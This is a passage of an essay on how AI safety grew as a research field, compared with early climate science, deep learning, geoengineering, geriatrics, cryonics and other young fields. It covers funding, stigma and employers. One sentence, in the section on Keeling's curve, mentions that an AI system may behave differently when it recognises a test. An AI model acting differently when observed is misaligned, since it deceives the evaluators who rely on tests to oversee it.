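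Still, very few people made climate change their main work. Weart thinks it would have been hard to find a hundred able and consistently dedicated researchers in the mid-1970s. A 1989 estimate put the number working full-time on the geophysics of climate change at 200 to 300. Growing from 100 to 250, the midpoint of that range, in 14 years takes only about 7% a year. By 2000 there were well over a thousand researchers, including those who studied the effects of warming on people and nature, and a 2015 survey identified about 4,000.

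The number of climate papers stalled between 1970 and 1975, then more than doubled each decade, although funding for climate research did not increase exceptionally in the 1980s. Growth in papers later sped up. *Climate Change Research in View of Bibliometrics* found ten times as many climate papers in 2010 as in 1991, while the number of scientific papers overall only about doubled.

The largest public programmes came after growth had begun. American federal spending on climate research was below $20 million in 1974. Congress put the US Global Change Research Program, which coordinates many agencies' work, into law in 1990, and by the end of that decade governments worldwide were spending perhaps $3–4 billion a year. This money made a much bigger profession possible, but it can't explain why researchers were already entering the field in the late 1970s. Smaller funding increases earlier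 in the 1970s may have helped, since a grant can take years to lead to a paper.

### What happened to those who spoke up

Climate scientists in the 1970s were nervous about recommending policies because they feared being seen as political actors rather than researchers. In a 1980 letter to a senator, the geochemist Wallace Broecker warned that rising CO2 would change the environment everywhere on the planet, but he said it shouldn't yet influence energy policy and asked for more research instead. By contrast, Reid Bryson, a meteorologist at Wisconsin, told anyone who would listen that people could cause a climate catastrophe, and his colleagues detested his claims that the science couldn't support.

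James Hansen, who led a NASA climate group in New York, came closer to being penalized for his work. In August 1981, he and six colleagues published a forecast of warming of "almost unprecedented magnitude" in the following century. The Department of Energy withdrew its funding from his group, and the blog All Our Yesterdays, citing a book about Hansen, reports that five people lost their jobs. The Ecologist's *Dr James Hansen* adds that other researchers heard they would lose their own funding if they used his group's models.

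If that warning was real, it looks like punishment, but the department was cutting climate research in general. Its plans had already led to a congressional hearing in March, five months before Hansen's paper appeared. Keeling was much quieter in public, yet he recalled in a memoir, quoted in *The Parrot and the Igloo*'s Notes, that the programme's new head told him he would get no more money from the department after 1982. Hansen's forecast may have made things worse for his group, but it might well have lost the money anyway. Hansen kept his post at NASA and gave his famous Senate testimony on global warming in 1988.

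The attacks became much uglier once governments began to consider limiting emissions. From the 1990s, some politicians and campaign groups accused climate scientists of fraud. Prominent researchers received hate mail and death threats, and opponents sued to get the researchers' private emails, hoping to find something embarrassing. Weart writes that corporations and conservatives spent large sums to spread doubt about warming.

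Yet the number of climate papers kept doubling every five or six years. Under the entry model, one possible reason is that, by then, most of the people who hired, reviewed and promoted climate scientists agreed with the researchers under attack. Abuse from strangers surely put some people off, but it doesn't stop anyone from getting tenure if the committee is on their side. Government employees were more exposed, because their critics could become their bosses after an election.

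Fear of criticism may have affected what scientists said more than what they studied. In 2007 Hansen warned of "scientific reticence", a habit of avoiding statements that critics might call alarmist. In 2013 Brysse and colleagues described a tendency in climate assessments to err "on the side of least drama", and Weart says they demonstrated it in at least some areas. This restraint need not come from career fears, because many scientists sincerely believe, with or without tenure, that a dramatic claim needs stronger evidence than a mild one.

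Rob Bensinger's argument about the silence of ML researchers has the same weakness. Climate scientists' restraint also didn't last. In a survey of scientists who wrote the UN climate panel's 2021 report, two thirds of respondents said they engaged in advocacy, though only about 40% replied and activists may have been more likely to answer.

### A curve that settled one dispute

AI safety has no equivalent of Keeling's measurements. By measuring continuously, he settled whether CO2 was building up in the air. Revelle had wanted a survey about every ten years. Scripps points out that a few scattered points would have left room for reasonable doubt about whether the rise was a random fluctuation or whether the later measurements were just better. Few people who see the whole curve raise those doubts.

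AI researchers have many tests of what their systems can do, but a test loses its value once systems answer nearly everything correctly, so nobody could keep using one for sixty years. There is also no agreed unit for how far a system's goals differ from what its developers intended. An AI system may also behave differently when it recognises a test, a problem Keeling did not have when measuring air.

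The history of climate science doesn't strongly support the idea that AI safety grew slowly because it lacked an equivalent of Keeling's curve. Keeling published the rise in carbon dioxide in 1960, but some fifteen years later the field still had perhaps a hundred dedicated researchers. His measurements couldn't show how much warming would follow. Scientists needed computer models for that, and these first gave plausible results in the 1970s. By 1980 nearly all experts agreed that dangerous warming was at least a serious possibility, and the number of papers had been growing steadily for a few years.

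Early climate science attracted researchers in much the same way as AI safety. In both fields, more people entered when researchers got a tool that made the danger more believable and gave them something to work on. These tools were climate models in the 1970s and large language models in the 2020s. A sudden increase in money does not explain the timing in either case.

Callendar and Keeling started with measurements, and most of their successors in climate science became alarmed only as the results came in. Bostrom and Yudkowsky instead started with an alarming argument about AI, and others later looked for experiments to test it. A cautious scientist in 1965 could study CO2 without taking any position on catastrophe, but an ML researcher in 2012 could not study AI safety that way, because people had not yet restated the worries as ordinary technical problems. This may be why AI safety researchers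 remember so much more ridicule than climate scientists do.

### Who paid and who hired

Governments paid for most climate research, while private donors have paid for most AI safety research outside companies. But government funding in the 1950s was more like private giving than this suggests. So few people worked in geophysics that officials knew most of them and funded those they trusted. Weart compares these officials to Renaissance princes. Coefficient Giving funded Jacob Tsimerman's institute at a speed that would not have surprised a naval research officer in 1955. Formal review became normal only as the community grew, and Keeling's work then did not fit well into the agencies' categories.

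Funding was insecure in both climate science and AI safety. An election ended the Department of Energy's programme and a bankruptcy ended the FTX Future Fund, though both fields kept growing afterwards. Climate scientists had more alternative funders, because several agencies had some reason to fund atmospheric research. They also drew on the same public funds as the rest of geophysics, so taking a grant didn't associate them with a movement their colleagues distrusted, as taking money from effective altruism can.

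Climate science differs most clearly from AI safety in who employs its researchers. In the 2015 survey, six in ten climate scientists worked at universities and most of the rest at other publicly funded institutions. Oil companies never became the main employers of people who studied the harm their products caused. Leading AI companies, by contrast, employ hundreds of safety staff. They also control access to the newest models, whereas a climate scientist could sample the air without an oil company's permission.

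The fossil-fuel industry paid for some of the research. DeSmog's *New Evidence Reveals Fossil Fuel Industry Sponsored Climate Science in 1954* (2024) describes the smog foundation that supported Keeling's first measurements. About 35 years later, several of the foundation's members and sponsors, including Chevron and BP, joined a multi-million-dollar campaign against climate policies. The electricity industry also gave Keeling's group an unexpected grant in 1982, because its leaders wanted to understand the greenhouse effect better. So companies can pay for good research on a danger and still fight the policies that follow from it. But these companies had little influence over scientists who could get their next grant from the government.

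AI companies employ many of the people who study AI's dangers, which creates conflicts of interest that early climate science mostly avoided, such as company review of papers and pay in shares. The nearest equivalent in climate science is government scientists whose political superiors limit what they can say. Around 1990, some of the scientists who denied human-caused warming received support from fossil-fuel companies. More strangely, the heads of leading AI companies signed a warning in 2023 about the risk of extinction from AI while continuing to build it.

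### Fifty years or ten

Fifty years passed between Callendar's talk and the founding of the UN climate panel in 1988. For most of that time the danger seemed too remote to act on. In about 1979, a scientist told an official that problems might develop in fifty years. The official replied, "Get back to me in forty-nine." Andrew Ng expressed much the same attitude to AI in his remark about overpopulation on Mars.

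Once under way, AI safety grew far faster than early climate science had. Its technical staff grew by about 35% a year between 2015 and 2025, while the number of climate researchers grew by roughly 7% a year between the mid-1970s and 1989. By these rough counts, AI safety had about 600 technical researchers in 2025, at least twice as many as climate science had in 1989, the year after the UN panel was founded. AI safety was therefore not unusually slow to attract people compared with early climate science, and it looks slow mainly because AI itself advanced so quickly.

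The slower pace gave climate science time to train its own experts. Someone who began a PhD in 1975 could become a professor, supervise several students and still be in mid-career when the UN panel published its first report in 1990. When applications surged after 2022, AI safety had few people who could supervise anyone. Yoshua Bengio forecast in 2023 that human-level AI could be as little as five years away. On that timeline, a student starting a PhD that autumn would barely finish before it arrived.

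## What do other young fields show about stigma, money and growth?

Early climate researchers met more indifference than ridicule. Other young fields are a closer match for early AI safety because they had to recruit people despite open opposition from established scientists.

The sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, tried to explain why some of these fields catch on. They were interested in groups of scholars who pursue a research programme against resistance from their colleagues, and they drew on failures as well as successes. They proposed four conditions that help:

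1. Respected scholars are unhappy with the direction of their field, and can afford to say so.
2. Members of the movement can get jobs, research money, publications and prestige.
3. The movement has places to recruit, such as departments, laboratories and conferences, where members spend enough time with newcomers to win them over.
4. Members describe their ideas in terms that already matter to the people they want to persuade.

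AI safety met each of these conditions at least partly by the end of 2016. Stuart Russell had spoken out, donors were making grants, Berkeley had a centre where students could work, and *Concrete Problems* had restated the worries as ML research. But the steep growth came only after 2020. Under the theory, these conditions make success more likely but don't guarantee it. The delay therefore doesn't refute the theory, though something else was still missing.

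Frickel thinks ideas win because their supporters build networks and alliances. He told Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, in the interview *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014) that scientists are largely mistaken to think the best new ideas drive science. A blog post, *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), objects that Frickel and Gross generalise about which conditions help but give little detail on how they help. A list of helpful conditions is also easy to match to any field that has already succeeded.

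### Deep learning's years out of favour

Deep learning is a good test of Frickel's view because its supporters were organised for years before most of their colleagues could see that the idea worked.

Neural networks attracted a lot of hype in the 1980s. In the 1990s, other ML methods did as well or better on the small data sets of the time. A large network trained on only a few thousand images would memorise them and do badly on new ones. In his slides for a talk, *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, Geoffrey Hinton summed up the decade as "Oh dear! Neural networks wiped out again." Yann LeCun told Communications of the ACM that people abandoned the whole idea from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s. They had good reason to, since researchers then usually got better results with other methods.

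Stigma also discouraged people from working on neural networks. Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning* quotes Yoshua Bengio as saying that around 2000 he had to "twist my students' arms" to get them to work on neural networks, because they were afraid that reviewers would reject their papers. He said reviewers did reject quite a few, for bad reasons such as that the field no longer did neural networks. In the BBC's *Vector Institute is just the latest in Canada's AI expansion*, Hinton said that other people regarded his approach as silly.

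These are recollections by people who later succeeded, like Shane Legg's stories about AGI, but some evidence dates from the time. Corfield (2006), in *Back from NIPS 2006*, reported from the main machine learning conference that neural networks had seemed outdated until a new way of training deep ones revived interest. In another year, the deep learning workshop was held the afternoon before the conference's official workshops and required separate registration. The blog post *NIPS workshops extended to 3 days* attributed this to a surplus of interesting workshops, and a commenter asked why the organisers had rejected the deep learning proposal.

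The entry model predicts that students enter early because they have little to lose, but Bengio's students held back even though he was keen. They needed conference papers to get a job, while he already had a job. The invented table may therefore understate how much an unpopular topic hurts a student's job prospects, at least in a field that judges people by how many papers they publish.

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) helped keep the group together. Sandusky (2024), in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, recounts that CIFAR had supported Hinton since 1987, and that in 2004 he, Bengio and others persuaded it to start a programme on how brains and machines learn. Hinton led it for ten years. Most computer scientists would probably have turned the proposal down, but Mel Silverman, who recommended the programme to CIFAR, was a physician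 by training, so he had no position in computer science to protect.

The programme cost about $10 million over its first ten years, or roughly $1 million a year. Kyle Myers estimated that it takes the same amount to move one biologist a short distance from their usual topic. CIFAR needed so little because it mostly supported people who already had university posts and believed in the idea. Its summer schools also gave them somewhere to recruit. The first, in 2005, had 28 students, and its successors have had more than 2,700. The programme for CIFAR's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007) lists Hinton teaching an efficient way to train deep networks and other speakers lecturing on human vision.

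Early members included LeCun and Andrew Ng. Many more researchers joined after neural networks produced breakthroughs in speech recognition in 2009, image classification in 2012 and translation in 2014. Hinton credits better hardware, more data and slightly better techniques. Large companies then invested heavily, and by about 2017 new PhDs in deep learning could reportedly earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. LeCun was surprised by how late this revolution came and how fast it went once the demonstrations were beyond dispute.

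Cheap support therefore seems to have kept a small group going through the bad years, while results brought in almost everybody else. It is hard to say how much later the results would have come without CIFAR. Faster chips and bigger data sets were coming anyway, and people outside the programme also worked on neural networks. One of them, Jürgen Schmidhuber, complained in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun cite one another heavily and don't properly credit earlier inventors. If he is right, the usual history gives the Canadian programme too much credit.

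Years of rejection didn't make the researchers who persisted more open to other unfashionable ideas. In 2015, for example, Bengio was still playing down the risks that worried David Krueger.

### Solar geoengineering after Crutzen

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, for example by spreading sulphur particles high in the atmosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. For decades most climate scientists avoided the subject. Many thought the idea might work, at least partly, but feared that discussing it would give governments an excuse not to cut emissions. The taboo around AGI had a different cause, since ML researchers who ignored it in 2005 usually thought it was far off or impossible.

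In August 2006, Paul Crutzen published an essay in *Climatic Change* arguing that scientists should study the sulphur method because efforts to cut emissions were failing. Crutzen was 72 and had shared a Nobel Prize for his work on the ozone layer. Some colleagues still opposed publication. Ralph Cicerone, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, supported it and wrote in the same issue that the opponents' reasons were not wholly scientific.

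Papers on solar geoengineering became much more common over the following decade. Much of the new work used computer models that climate scientists already had, so they could easily simulate dimming the sun and write up the results without giving up other research. Crutzen's essay probably helped, but rising emissions also made the idea look more relevant every year.

Experiments outdoors have gone much less well. In 2021, a Harvard team called off a balloon flight in Sweden that would only have tested equipment, after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous Saami people. Harvard ended the project in 2024. In 2022, a group of academics published an open letter calling on governments to refuse public money for developing the technology.

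Crutzen made solar geoengineering respectable enough to publish on in a journal but didn't settle whether anyone should pursue it. Hinton's 2023 warning about AI had a similar effect. The two cases suggest that a senior scientist's support helps most when colleagues can contribute using the tools they already have.

### Geriatrics, where nobody doubted the need

By the early 1980s, American geriatrics, the medical care of old people, had too few doctors even though it was a credible field. It had journals, textbooks and professional societies, and everyone could see that the large generation born after the Second World War would grow old.

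*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) describes how the John A. Hartford Foundation gave up most of its other work to build up geriatrics. The foundation paid for training centres, doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers, new courses and awards, and it trained people to teach geriatrics as well as practise it. It also worked with its grantees to get questions about old patients into medical licensing exams, which gave every medical school a reason to teach the subject. By 2012 it had made 560 grants worth $451 million, averaging about $800,000 each.

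Muehlhauser has little doubt that geriatrics would have grown much more slowly without this money, though some projects had disappointing results. His main source was a conversation with Norman Volk of the Hartford Foundation, and another was the foundation's annual report, so his judgment relies heavily on the funder's view of its own work.

Grants didn't change what geriatricians earn. They need extra training after qualifying in general or family medicine, but usually earn less than colleagues who skip it, partly because American health insurance pays better for procedures than for long consultations. The speciality also has less prestige than surgery or cardiology, and many of its training places stay empty every year.

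Unlike geriatrics, which struggles to attract trainees, the MATS fellowship turns away about 95% of its applicants. A foundation can pay for training places and persuade schools to teach a subject, but even $451 million over thirty years is small compared with the lifetime earnings of a whole profession. AI safety never had to close a pay gap with grants alone, because AI companies began to pay some safety researchers as much as other technical staff. If those companies cut their safety teams, the field might have more trouble recruiting, as geriatrics does.

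### Two fields that antagonised their neighbours

Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Molecular nanotechnology is the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal for tiny machines that would build almost anything by placing atoms one at a time. Neither field has grown much, despite decades of devoted advocacy and some philanthropic money. Cryonics companies had preserved only about 250 people when Muehlhauser wrote, half a century after the practice began.

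Muehlhauser noticed that advocates in both fields had made similar choices. They wrote for the general public before they had done much technical work, and the press gave them a lot of attention. They also spoke dismissively of the scientists closest to their subject (cryobiologists in one case and chemists in the other), whom they needed to recruit. Many of these scientists resented that ideas with little evidence got more coverage than their own research, and some wrongly suspected that the publicity was bringing in large grants.

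The scientists then pushed back. According to a history by the cryonicist Mike Darwin, cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. The cryobiologists' professional societies passed over members with links to cryonics for promotion or asked them to resign, and changed their rules to keep others out. They threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so cryonicists had to build their own. Drexler fared somewhat better, but the American government largely left him out of its national nanotechnology programme in the early 2000s and backed more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

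Muehlhauser warns that Darwin, who was on one side of this dispute, may be biased. But if the account is accurate, cryobiologists who took an interest in cryonics faced a far more definite career penalty than any documented for AI safety. Krueger's colleagues thought he was crazy, but no learned society changed its rules to exclude him.

Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology may have failed to grow because their central claims were doubtful. Muehlhauser accepts that this might be the whole explanation, and he is very unsure whether the quarrels made any difference.

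AI safety helps a little in choosing between these explanations. Its early advocates also wrote for the public and annoyed many ML researchers, but the field grew anyway. Meanwhile, ML researchers were building the kind of system the advocates had warned about, whereas nobody has built Drexler's assembler or revived a frozen patient. The quarrels may still have delayed AI safety by some years, but they evidently didn't stop it from growing once the technology arrived.

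### Do the obvious methods work?

Muehlhauser concluded from his case studies that funders have tried most of the obvious ways to build up a field, and that these often work. For an academic field, he lists workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships, centres and requests for proposals.

Law and economics, which uses economic theory to analyse legal rules, is one of the clearer successes. From the 1970s the legal scholar Henry Manne raised money for seminars that taught economics to law professors, and later to judges. By 1990, 40% of American federal judges had attended one. He also ran a fellowship that supported economics students through a law degree, and 16 of its 33 fellows got academic posts. The Olin Foundation then paid for programmes at leading law schools, and other schools felt pressure to keep up.

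Manne's students and colleagues also had good career reasons to join. Hardly anyone had applied economics to most areas of law, so a newcomer could write something important in weeks. Douglas Baird, later dean of the University of Chicago Law School, joked that he got tenure by pointing out that "a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow". He remembered articles that went from idea to acceptance by a major law review in four days. An ML student who took up AI safety in 2012 could not expect such quick publication or career rewards.

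Bioethics had a different advantage. Doctors didn't want the work, so they didn't keep newcomers out as cryobiologists did. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. New treatments and research scandals were raising hard questions, but doctors mostly regarded them as a distraction. Philosophers, theologians and lawyers took over the subject, with perhaps $10–20 million from foundations and other early funders by the end of the 1970s. By 1984, 84% of medical schools required a course.

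Muehlhauser acknowledges spending little time on most of these cases. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly, but only by reading or skimming a few of the main histories. He studied the other cases more quickly and impressionistically, mostly without citing sources. He wanted to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement, which includes law and economics, and relied mainly on one book that impressed him. He found that fields vary enormously in how much of their growth comes from deliberate effort rather than outside events.

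"Often work" also means only that fields frequently grew after somebody paid for workshops and fellowships. Some of those fields might have grown without them.

### The fields nobody writes about

Successful fields leave more records than failed ones. Their founders write memoirs, their institutes publish anniversary histories, and historians want to know where an important subject came from. When a field fails, its members go back to other work and few people ask them about it.

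This can make a useless method look excellent. Suppose funders try workshops and fellowships in 100 young fields, and 20 of the fields succeed, as many as would have succeeded without help. Historians write about all 20 successes but only 10 of the 80 failures. Someone who reads every history will then see a success rate of 67% (20 of 30), when the true rate was 20%.

Muehlhauser's choice of cases was open to this problem because he preferred fields with good sources, but he did include cryonics and nanotechnology, so his sample isn't only successes. Open Philanthropy's *History of Philanthropy*, a list of studies that the grantmaker commissioned or supported, leans more towards successes, including the campaign for marriage equality, the passage of the Affordable Care Act and the falling price of HIV drugs.

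Good funders also tend to pick fields that are about to grow. Megan Kinniment's *Self-Sustaining Fields Literature Review* reports that fairly simple measures, such as a change in the average age of the papers researchers cite, can predict with some accuracy which areas will grow rapidly within three years. A donor who follows the same signs, even by instinct, will fund many fields that go on to grow. Coefficient Giving expanded its technical AI safety grants in 2025, after better models had made experiments easier, so later growth will make those grants look successful whether or not they caused it.

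A fairer test would compare the fields a funder chose with those it seriously considered but turned down. Foundations seldom publish their shortlists. Frickel told Muehlhauser that he most wanted to see studies comparing many movements, and that a study of one movement, though rich in detail, can't support general conclusions.

Ben Snodin and Kinniment came closer to this in 2021 with a set of technology fields that included atomically precise manufacturing, another name for Drexler's idea. They asked when each field became self-sustaining, meaning that it no longer depended on a small group of people or funders. Eight of the fields did, after a median of 18 years. The fastest, genetic circuits, took 5 years and the slowest, meat grown from cells, took 63. These times depend heavily on the starting date, which for meat is in the 1950s, when one man began working on it. In *Micro Summaries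 on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, Snodin and Kinniment call their explanations for the growth speculative.

By this definition, AI safety is partly self-sustaining. Its dedicated organisations still depend on a few donors, but most of the people who publish on safety at the main ML conferences don't. If the field began in 2000 and reached this point around 2023, it took 23 years, which is close to the median for these eight fields. That median excludes fields that never became self-sustaining, so the typical young field does worse.

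### What AI safety's funders took from this

Muehlhauser wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, AI safety's largest donor. He chose cases partly because they resembled research on AI risk as the organisation saw it in mid-2016, and he expected to apply the lessons to that research first. He and the donor were therefore deliberately studying how fields grow.

Open Philanthropy went on to use most of the methods on his list, but it had paid for the Berkeley centre and some of the 2015 grants before the report came out in April 2017. The case studies may have given it more confidence in a plan it was already following. People in the wider movement took some notice of the report too. The EA Forum wiki entry *Field-building* recommends it as further reading and gives scholarships, conferences and payments that free academics from teaching as examples of field-building.

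Any influence from the warning about cryonics and nanotechnology is harder to trace. *Concrete Problems* took the approach the warning would suggest, but it appeared ten months before the report. In 2023, people worried about extinction took their case to the public again, this time with Hinton and Bengio on their side.
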